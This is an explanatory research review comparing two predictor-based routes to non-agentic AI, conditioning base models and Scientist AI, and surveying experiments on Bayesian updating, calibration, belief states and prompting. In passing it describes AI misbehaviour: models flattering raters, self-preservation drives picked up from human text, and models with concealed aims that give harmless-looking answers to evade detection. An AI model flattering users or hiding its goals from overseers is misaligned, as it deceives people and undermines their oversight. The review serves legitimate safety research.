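# Testing two predictor-based routes to non-agentic AI on present-day models

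## Two ways to build a predictor, and what each claims

A predictor estimates what is true or what someone will observe. An agent chooses its outputs for the effects they will have. Most AI products combine the two. Developers train a network to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant, and increasingly let the assistant carry out tasks on its own. Some safety researchers would rather stop at prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the text predictor and getting useful work from it by carefully choosing the text it has to continue. The other proposal, Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, a non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It would train a different sort of predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested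 AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed technical account.

### Base models, post-training and Bayes' rule

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the model receives a passage from a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. This is called next-token prediction, and the resulting model is called a base model. To write text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the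 passage and runs the model again.

A base model does not inherently treat its input as a request from a user. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, because the internet also contains exam papers. Its probabilities are conditional on the text it receives, so researchers use the term "conditioning" for getting useful output from a predictor by choosing the text or facts its prediction depends on, without giving it a goal.

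Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, collect human ratings of its replies, or apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. When the scores come from people's ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Scientist AI takes its training target from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is a set of probabilities held before seeing some data and a posterior is what they become afterwards. For a hypothesis h and data D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior as P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D). Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, then reads a press release asserting it. If companies issue such releases in 80% of cases where the claim is true and 30% of cases where it is false, the posterior is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24),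 or 0.4. A second, equally reliable release from an unconnected company raises it to 0.64, whereas a copy of the first release would leave it at 0.4. Whether the drug works is a latent truth variable, which the reader never observes and has to infer from evidence such as who asserted it. The reader is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the claims he gives a probability of 0.4 turn out to be true.

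### Why some researchers prefer a predictor

Bengio and colleagues start from an old argument that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal. They trace the danger to what they call implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Pre-training on human writing plausibly teaches a model to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Post-training adds another pressure by rewarding outputs for their effect on the people who rate them, and one familiar result is that models flatter users.

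Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and propose pursuing intelligence while limiting the other two. They define goal-directedness as favouring one outcome over another when all else is equal. A classifier that gives one class double weight has such a preference, whereas an ordinary classifier trained on observed frequencies does not. By this definition, a model trained only on the distribution of human text is not goal-directed relative to its corpus, though a developer can easily make it so through surrounding software, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. This view is common to both proposals and explains why both present the later stages of current practice as less trustworthy than prediction.

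An accurate text predictor given half of a scam letter will write the rest, and if the likeliest author of a document is a malicious AI, it will write what that AI would write. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. A predictor also accomplishes little until something acts on its predictions. Bengio and colleagues propose handling that part with explicit code, which they call a Scaffold, so that auditors can read the goals. They concede that the whole system may be an agent even when the predictor inside it is not.

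### The two routes in outline

**Conditioning** starts with an ordinary base model. The user gives it a document, or the start of one, whose likeliest continuation would be useful, and the model outputs that continuation. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a predictor of camera footage, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into web pages and web pages into training data. A prompt serves as evidence that this camera has recorded a certain text, and a good predictor infers what sort of world would have produced it. Their recurring example is AI safety research, where the model would predict what able human researchers write, perhaps in more favorable circumstances than today's. They expect the method to be safe because the objective is simple, which they think makes it relatively unlikely that pre-training produces a system with a concealed aim, and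 they would back this up by inspecting the model's internals. They would also use only prompts that lead the model to predict humans and not other AIs. They think the method can scale only as far as what some person or group of people could plausibly produce.

**Scientist AI** starts with a step called contextualization, which rewrites each training record as either an established fact, such as a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem, or a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a given time and place. Established facts and unverified hypotheses are both written in factual syntax, a notation reserved for statements about the world. The Scientist AI Predictor takes a statement in this notation, with any relevant context, and returns a probability. In LawZero's example, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the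 output is 0.05. The target is the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating a broad prior over causal models of the world on one fixed dataset. For harder queries, a component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that bear on the answer, and the system averages over them. Labeling human writing as communication acts should keep the Predictor from copying the goals and lies in it, since these are treated as evidence about their authors. Consequence invariance, the requirement that no training signal depend on the outputs' effects on the world, should remove any incentive to steer events. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a harm its designers have named, and withholds the answer if the estimate exceeds a set threshold.

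The Montreal sentence is a convenient place to see the two apart. A base model that receives it returns probabilities for the words that follow, and these depend on who tends to write such sentences and why. Nothing in them is the chance of rain. Hubinger and colleagues accept the limitation. One can condition a text predictor on a document which reports that a diamond is in the vault, they argue, and never on the diamond's being there. They illustrate this with an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" it wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report", after a safety research group, in front of the heading, the model produced a report that claimed to contain one. The new prompt changed what kind of document the model predicted, and the experimenters could not tell whether the result was the best solution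 the model was capable of. (That model had already been through post-training, so the trial illustrates conditioning more than it tests it.)

Scientist AI is an attempt to ask about the diamond. It is uncertain whether a trained network would attach the intended meaning to a statement in factual syntax, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly dealt with the problem of eliciting what a model represents internally but does not put into words. They call a prediction "honest" if it follows from the prior and the data without regard to its effects. An honest prediction can therefore be wrong about the world, even if it matches the posterior perfectly, when the prior is poor or the data are thin.

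### The claims and what it takes to test them

Each route depends on claims that experiments could contradict. The first four rows below are based on the open questions at the end of Hubinger and colleagues' paper. The other four are based on the assumptions in Bengio and colleagues' arguments and the tests they suggest.

| Route | Claim | What a test needs | Does the test exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
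| Conditioning | Base models are well described as predictors of the world behind their text | Base models of several sizes; questions that bring out goal pursuit; altered texts with a known correct continuation, such as a physics textbook set in seven spatial dimensions | In part. Hubinger and colleagues point to early results on the questions and only sketch the altered-text experiment |
| Conditioning | Prompts can elicit the needed abilities | Tasks that a post-trained model can do, and a search for prompts that get the same from its base model | The materials exist wherever a developer releases both versions |
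| Conditioning | Post-training acts like conditioning | The same model before, during and after post-training; a human baseline; an attempt to recover the original predictions | In part. Early results exist on how answers shift with more RLHF |
| Conditioning | Careful prompts change what is predicted as intended | Prompts that vary one circumstance (date, source, a collapse in chip production), and a check on whether the model predicts a human or an AI | Informal trials with future dates on GPT-3.5 models; otherwise a proposal |
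| Scientist AI | Source labels separate fact from assertion | A contextualized corpus, and a matching model trained on the same text without labels | Not at the intended scale, for want of the corpus |
| Scientist AI | Queries in factual syntax return truth | The same claim put as a fact and as something a source said; paraphrases, translations and contradictions; topics on which the corpus holds almost only assertions | Bengio and colleagues describe the test and report no results |
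| Scientist AI | Training approaches the posterior | Problems small enough for an exact posterior, and a training objective whose only minimum is that posterior | The objective exists as a requirement; convergence is an assumption |
| Scientist AI | Training does not select for hidden goals | Many independent training runs, and a search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss | A protocol on paper, which can refute the claim and cannot certify it |

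The conditioning claims depend on the claim in the top row, that base models are well described as predictors. If they are not, a careful prompt acts on some other mechanism, and there is little reason to trust its effect in an unfamiliar case. The claim about post-training, known as the fine-tuning-as-conditioning hypothesis, is that post-training only selects among the authors or characters that the base model could already predict. Hubinger and colleagues call it plausible but uncertain. It also matters to people with no interest in conditioning, because if it holds, a developer who hopes that RLHF will produce something other than a predictor may not get it. If it fails, the conditioning route is limited to prompts, step-by-step reasoning and "soft prompts", which replace words with numerical inputs found by an optimiser.

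The hypothesis is hard to test. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking models what they would do if people wanted to shut them down, or whether they want money, and treating certain answers as signs of agentic behaviour. But a predictor conditioned on a human author should also produce objections to its own death, so they want to compare the models' answers with people's. If a post-trained model gave such answers much more often than people do, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, though not decisive, since the model might be predicting an unusually driven character. A model with a concealed aim could also give harmless-looking answers.

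Scientist AI's claim about hidden goals matters because its claim about the posterior will never hold exactly. A Predictor that matched the posterior on every query could not have an agenda of its own, although the guardrail would still have to be adequate for the harms in question. Because real training runs stop short of an exact match, Bengio and colleagues offer a theorem that bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor. The bound depends on quantities that they admit nobody can compute directly in practice.

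### What Scientist AI still lacks

The Predictor returns truth probabilities where a language model returns words, but Bengio and colleagues don't expect it to need a new kind of neural network. They claim that a good Predictor could in principle recover next-token prediction with the same architectures, dataset and computing power as a standard language model. For example, given a record that a reporter wrote "The river burst its", one can form a statement for each possible next token, saying that the reporter's sentence continued with one of the completions that begin with that token. The Predictor's probabilities for these statements are a next-token distribution. Bengio and colleagues present this as an engineering requirement and have not verified it in practice, so it shows only that the architecture is not the obvious obstacle.

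The largest missing piece is the corpus. Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization "solely at the level of requirements" and supply no finished algorithm. The requirements are fairly definite: every record must fall into one of the two classes, communication acts must carry their source, venue and date, and doubtful cases must default to communication acts. A working labeller would have to apply these rules to a body of text comparable to what language models train on, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to make some mistakes. They also leave efficient approximation of the posterior, with calibrated uncertainty, to future work. Finally, someone would have to train the network. The design starts it from random weights because Fornasiere and colleagues think such a network is not intelligent and has no coherent goals.

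LawZero does not appear to have released any of this. On 25 November 2026, its *Research* page listed three papers and no trained Predictor, contextualized corpus or code. The papers were the non-technical overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, the 2025 paper in which Bengio and others first proposed Scientist AI, and a paper reporting that existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The page is incomplete, since it omits the 2026 safety paper, and LawZero could have announced a model elsewhere. The overview, which is undated, describes the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

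Bengio and colleagues also mention an experiment that needs fewer resources, although it departs from their design. It would fine-tune an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective on contextualized data, then test whether the model's reasoning becomes more accurate or its behaviour safer. They think the result could count as evidence. It would need careful interpretation, because the starting model has already learned from unlabelled text to imitate the people who wrote it. If the fine-tuned model kept repeating popular falsehoods, the fault might lie in that earlier training rather than the Scientist AI method. Good answers would be ambiguous too, because the model could have learned them before fine-tuning.

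## Whether base models behave like predictors of the world

Both routes depend on a network learning something about the world from text. The conditioning route needs this to be true of base models as they are. Scientist AI would train on relabelled text, but people would still have written most of it. Hubinger and colleagues treat the parts of the world that produced a text as hidden states that the predictor has to infer. They think this plausibly describes current language models, but they don't claim that a network literally performs such an inference.

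If a base model behaves like a predictor of the world, its probabilities should have several properties that researchers can measure. They should be well calibrated. They should also be coherent, meaning that they do not contradict one another, so a model that gives an event a probability of 0.7 should give 0.3 to the event not happening. When evidence arrives, the probabilities should change by the amount Bayes' rule gives. A model can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is well calibrated but ignores evidence about each day's weather.

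A base model may not answer a question, so researchers usually measure the probability it gives to a chosen continuation. Many of the newer studies use post-trained models, and their results may not apply to base models.

### Updating on evidence

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models only. One of their texts describes a conversation about literature in which the speaker mentions a taste for "social observers" and then names a favourite author. In separate runs they measured the probability the model gave each author without the remark, the probability it gave the remark after each author's name, and the probability it gave each author after the remark. Bayes' rule links these quantities:

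odds after the remark = odds before × P(remark | Austen) / P(remark | Shakespeare)

If the model starts with even odds and gives the remark four times the probability after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, the odds should become 4 to 1 in Austen's favor. Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons across ten subject categories. The table shows a small and a large model from each of the five families. The correlation is between the shift Bayes' rule requires and the shift the model made, both on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 would mean the model shifted by the full amount.

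| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Shifts in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
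| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

The models usually moved in the right direction, and the larger ones did so more reliably, but all of them moved too little. At a slope of 0.457, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 2.9. Imran and colleagues cannot fully explain this, but they suspect it is related to the remarks being much less probable than the names. Errors in the estimated likelihoods would also flatten the slope, so some of the shortfall may come from the measurement. The correlation can miss this shortfall, since a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. Their largest model has about 15 billion parameters, and they warn against extrapolating to bigger ones.

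By contrast, according to Imran and colleagues, earlier work by Fluri and others (2023) found that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, although larger models did better on other checks for violations of logic and probability. Imran and colleagues think the difference comes from the scoring, because a measure based on error size can penalise a model for being more confident. Both GPT models are also post-trained, so the comparison with base models is uncertain.

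Coin flips allow a cleaner check because the right answer can be calculated. A person who starts with no view about a coin's bias and then sees h heads in t flips should put the chance of heads on the next flip at (1 + h) / (2 + t). Eight heads in ten flips gives 0.75. *BayesBench* (2026) shows models up to 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, and has them predict the next. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones often went too near 0 or 1. The larger models' overconfidence is the opposite of what Imran and colleagues saw in base models. The conversational format suits assistants, so the two tests may differ in the kind of model tested as well as the kind of evidence.

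Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that most of the error in their coin experiments came from the models' skewed starting probabilities, which the models then updated roughly as they should. The flips in the prompt also influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did. So when someone conditions a model by describing the circumstances, the rest of the prompt may count for more than the description.

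### The martingale test

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without a change to its weights. Xie and others argued in 2021 that it amounts to implicit Bayesian inference, in which the examples are evidence about the process that generated them. Falck, Wang and Holmes devised a test of this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), based on what happens when a model conditions on its own output.

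Suppose a predictor has seen 3 heads in 8 flips and puts the chance of heads next at 0.4, as the formula above requires. Now let it generate the next flip itself, add that flip to the record and predict again. A made-up flip contains no information about the coin. A made-up head raises the estimate to 5/11 and a made-up tail lowers it to 4/11, but the predictor generates heads 40% of the time, and 0.4 × 5/11 + 0.6 × 4/11 is again 0.4. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale: its expected future value equals its present value. In symbols, for any number of steps k,

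P(Z at step n+1 | first n observations) = P(Z at step n+k | first n observations)

The rule applies where the order of the observations doesn't matter, as with patients in a randomised trial. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it generates more results, its forecast for a patient depends on how many generated patients came before. They call this "introspective hallucination" because the model's predictions change on average without any new data.

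The study tested Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4 on coin flips, numbers from a bell curve, and short texts about patients with or without a symptom and a disease. It compared statistics from each model's self-generated sequences with the range that a standard Bayesian model would produce. After 50 real coin flips, most models stayed within that range over 25 generated flips, but they strayed outside it more often over 100. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient texts.

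Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is right if "Bayesian" means exact inference, though they concede that no language model could be expected to meet that standard. Even a small chance of error at each step makes an error likely somewhere on a long path. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept most paths short and removed outliers, which makes the failures on the bell-curve data stronger evidence than those on long runs of coin flips.

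They also found that the largest GPT-3 model did better on the coins than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4, and suggest that this may be because the two later models were instruction-tuned. If so, the base models in this study were the better predictors, though the three models also differ in many ways other than post-training.

In a reply titled *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), a group led by the company Hassana Labs, accept that models violate the rule and measure how much this worsens their predictions. They score each prediction by a penalty in bits, with one bit for predicting a fair coin, and report how far a model's average penalty exceeds that of an exact Bayesian predictor. After 256 examples with two possible outcomes, the extra penalty was 0.020 bits per prediction for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 for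 a 14-billion-parameter one. With four outcomes, it was 0.039 and 0.022. These figures come after mixing in a 1% share of equal probabilities, which prevents very large penalties. On a harder task, predicting the next digit in pairs of related numbers, the 7-billion model's extra penalty fell from 0.388 bits after 25 examples to 0.131 after 100. The main models were instruction-tuned, and the base version appears only in experiments that altered positions or internal activations.

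The two results are compatible because Chlon and colleagues scored predictions of the next real observation, whereas Falck and colleagues had the model continue from its own samples. The conditioning route is closer to the second case, because a model writing a long research report conditions on thousands of its own tokens. Small errors on real data are therefore reassuring about one-step forecasts but less informative about how a long generated document will turn out.

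In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (7 billion). They had each model answer the same question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in its context. The model's answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few independently drawn answers in the prompt reduced the early drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to agree with its own later predictions.

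Predictions that settled after repeated answering were not necessarily accurate or well calibrated. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama scored 78% when asked directly and 50% after repeated answering with no independent answers in the prompt. Including five independent answers brought the score back to 78%, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.197, compared with 0.107 when asked directly. The log penalty, which weights confident errors heavily, improved from 3.04 to 0.88. Adding fine-tuning reduced the average gap to 0.067. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence is necessary for Bayesian prediction but does not guarantee calibration.

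*Martingale Score* (2025) adapts the idea to written reasoning. A reasoner's starting belief should not predict which way the belief will move, so the score comes from regressing the change in belief on the starting belief. A positive score means reasoning tends to entrench the model's initial leaning.

### Beliefs inside the network

These tests all measure outputs. Other researchers have looked inside networks for the inferred hidden states, usually with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a symbol at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins midway has to infer the position in the cycle. After a single 1, the chance is 2/3 that it was the fixed 1 and 1/3 that it was the random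 bit. If another 1 follows, it must be the random bit, so the next symbol has to be 0.

The observer's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the positions. It contains more information than a prediction of the next symbol. For example, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next both before any symbols arrive and after the observer has seen 0 followed by 1, but the observer knows the position exactly only in the second case.

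Shai and colleagues trained a small network to predict the output of a process with three hidden states, then fitted a linear map from its internal activations to the belief states they had calculated. The map recovered the fractal pattern that the theory predicts, and the pattern vanished when they shuffled which belief state went with which input. In a second process, with 36 belief states, many of the states give identical predictions for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The network therefore represented more than its predictions for the next symbol, although it was trained only to predict that symbol.

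The same thing happens in large models when the process appears only in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed themselves. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear maps recovered the belief states from the later activations with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. When the researchers edited the activations to encode a different belief state, the model's prediction shifted to match it.

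The models' predictions were less impressive than their internal representations. The largest Qwen model typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also selected processes that the models could predict well, and they acknowledge that a linear map can find structure a network does not use. Developers often release such models in both base and instruction-tuned versions, so this is evidence about language models in general, not base models in particular.

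*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes an experiment that falls between predicting letters from an artificial process and predicting newspaper articles about the real world. A base model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, wrote 400,000 short documents while the experimenter pushed its activations towards one of eight unrelated features. The features were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new model of 110 million parameters only on the resulting text.

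An ideal observer with full knowledge of the process could identify the active feature 76.2% of the time. A linear readout of the new model was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A second model, trained on text whose features followed one another at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising features, and only a little from learning how one follows another.

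Researchers don't yet know whether large models hold belief states about the variables that matter in ordinary prose. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports some preliminary candidates from a search for such states in pretrained models.

### Calibration and the results of experiments

It would help both routes to know how post-training affects calibration. An experiment could put the same questions to a base model and its post-trained version, then compare the probability each model gives its answers with how often those answers are right. None of the studies above does this. The GPT models that Falck and colleagues compared differ in too many ways to substitute for this comparison, and Kim and colleagues measured calibration only after instruction tuning. When Llama was asked directly, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.107 on the common-sense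 questions, 0.125 on school science questions and 0.246 on a small general-knowledge test. The last error is large, but without figures for the base model we can't tell how much of any of these errors post-training caused.

A stricter test uses questions whose answers nobody had written down when the model was trained. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, all from studies published after March 2025. Frontier models answered between 14% and 26% of them correctly, and human specialists about 20%.

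The specialists could tell which questions they were likely to get right. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time even when they reported very high confidence and rated the question as highly feasible. For someone using an AI to decide which experiments to run, this is a worse problem than the low scores, because it leaves no way to pick out the good predictions.

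The result concerns models that answer questions and rate their own confidence, which is assistant behaviour, so it doesn't show that a base model's token probabilities are equally uninformative. It also dates from January 2026, and a rerun on newer models would need new questions because those models' training text may include the published results.

### Dates, cutoffs and models of the past

To get research that does not exist yet, a user of the conditioning route might put a future date at the top of a document and let the model continue. But the model was trained only on text from before a cutoff date. Hubinger and colleagues treat a document's date as another hidden variable for the model to estimate, and they say it is unclear whether training on past text generalises to later times. Given a future date, a model could forecast, or it could write the kind of text that already carries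 future dates, such as science fiction. In their informal trials, models seemed not to use some of the available clues, and an article about snowy weather in New York passed as authentic even in July.

Later researchers have mostly used a simpler measure called surprise, which is higher when a model gives a text lower probability. They measure it on text about dated events, and it should rise for events after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a language model of classical Chinese, adds that the rise should be compared with a control model's, since text about some periods may be harder to predict for other reasons. Researchers have also estimated where a model's knowledge really stops by measuring surprise on successive monthly versions of Wikipedia. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a Polish counterpart, cites evidence that models do worse on text from after their training period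 and that making them larger does not by itself fix this.

A jump in surprise shows that the model's probabilities differ for past and later events. It doesn't show that the model would forecast when given a future date, or that a date in the prompt can make a modern model write as if it knew nothing about later events. Underwood and others (2025), whose work *Lüshi-1840* cites, argue that prompting and fine-tuning do not remove anachronism. If they are right, a date in a prompt is weaker evidence to the model than would be ideal for the conditioning route.

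Several groups have therefore set the date limit in the training data, where no prompt can override it. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists a number of these projects. Göttlich and others built Ranke-4B, a set of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve much smaller models, each with a cutoff between 2011 and 2022, intended for forecasting research in which the model must not have read about the events it forecasts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens and wrote a test of 2,344 historical events to check what it knows and whether its knowledge stops at the cutoff. Such models should also appeal to Hubinger and colleagues because text from before the First World War contains nothing written by an AI, so a model trained on it learns to predict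 only human writers.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) give the most detailed results on later events. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*, grouped by decade. Surprise rose after the cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This fits a model that anticipates the near future better than the distant future, but names and words that did not exist in 1930 could also raise surprise at descriptions of later decades.

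Later text that leaked into the training data also makes the result harder to interpret. Levine and colleagues tried to filter out such material, including modern introductions to old books, but an earlier version of talkie could describe Roosevelt's New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks would lower its surprise at the 1940s and make the jump appear too late. Levine and colleagues call the analysis an early attempt and plan better tests of how forecasts improve with model size and worsen further into the future. So far they have measured how the model's surprise changes over time, but not how often its expectations about the 1930s would have come true.

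Post-training can also expose a historical model to modern influence. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues generated example exchanges from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar old books, but used a modern AI model, Claude, to judge its replies. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour in anachronistic ways, and an earlier version spoke in listicles after post-training. Experiments on a historical model's predictions about the future should therefore use the base version.

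Levine and colleagues also trained a second model with the same architecture and amount of computation on recent web text. Talkie did about as well as this model on basic language and arithmetic, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense from a 1930 standpoint roughly halved the gap, and they attribute some of the rest to faulty scans of old pages.

In another experiment they showed a series of these pre-1931 models a few examples of Python, a programming language created decades after the cutoff, and asked for new functions, allowing 100 attempts per problem. The models did far worse than their modern counterparts but improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was a simple one-line program or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the best case, the prompt included a function that shifts each letter forward by five places, and the model changed a plus sign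 to a minus to produce the function that shifts each letter back.

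## What prompting can elicit and what fine-tuning changes

A good predictor is useful only if people can get work out of it. Two of the open problems listed at the end of the 2023 proposal for conditioning bear on this. The first is whether prompting can make a base model do anything that its post-trained version does. If it can, developers who worry about post-training could skip it. The second is whether post-training acts like a conditional, as the fine-tuning-as-conditioning hypothesis claims.

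A test of what prompting can elicit should count only prompts that someone could write without knowing the answer, because a prompt could otherwise contain the answer and ask for a copy. One such prompt that works shows that prompting is enough for that task, but a hundred failed prompts don't show that no prompt would work.

### Example dialogues in the prompt

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They gave 1,000 queries to the chat version of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and recorded its replies, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. At every position, they then gave the base model the query and the reply so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens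 that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Names and facts were usually the base model's first choice too.

This makes post-training look shallower than it may be. The base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written, so the agreement doesn't mean it would have written the same reply on its own. In a reply of 200 tokens, 8% is about 16 places where it would probably have produced a different token.

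Lin and colleagues then tried to get assistant behaviour from base models by prompting alone. Their method, URIAL, puts a short set of rules and three fixed question-and-answer pairs before the user's question. The example answers open by welcoming the query, go through the points in a list and close with a summary. The base model continues the document, and the likely continuation is an answer in the same style. They report that, on a test of 1,000 instructions they assembled, prompted base models could match or beat the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and the chat version of Llama 2 70B.

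The result held up less well on MT-Bench, a standard test used in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024). In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10.

| Model family | First answer: URIAL | First answer: post-trained | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
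| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting roughly matched post-training for Llama 2 but fell behind in the stronger model families, especially on follow-up questions. Part of the gap came from the prompt, whose examples were all single exchanges. With two-turn examples, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the post-trained version. Adding more good examples raised scores until the prompt had somewhere between 10 and 30, after which they levelled off. A search for the best examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-answer score to 7.81, close to the post-trained version's 8.27, but the search chose examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself, which inflates the score.

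Zhao and colleagues also altered the examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.95 with the normal examples, 6.83 with the answers alone, and 4.48 with the questions alone, which was worse than with no examples. When they used six examples and paired each answer with the wrong question, the score fell to 2.13. These results fit the idea that a predictor infers what kind of document it is in, since a document whose answers never match the questions will probably continue that way.

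Much of URIAL's success came from how tokens were sampled. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens, and at zero the most probable token is always chosen. At temperature zero with a penalty on repetition, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, took the idea of drawing tokens differently much further. Researchers had suggested that reinforcement learning mainly "sharpens" a base model, making its likely outputs likelier still. If so, it should be possible to write the sharpened distribution down and sample from it with no training. For a whole response x and an exponent α, they define it as

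π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where p is the base model's probability and the sum runs over all possible responses. In most experiments α was 4, so a response twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. One way to picture this is to have the base model write four independent drafts, and keep the text only if all four come out identical. The surviving texts follow exactly this distribution.

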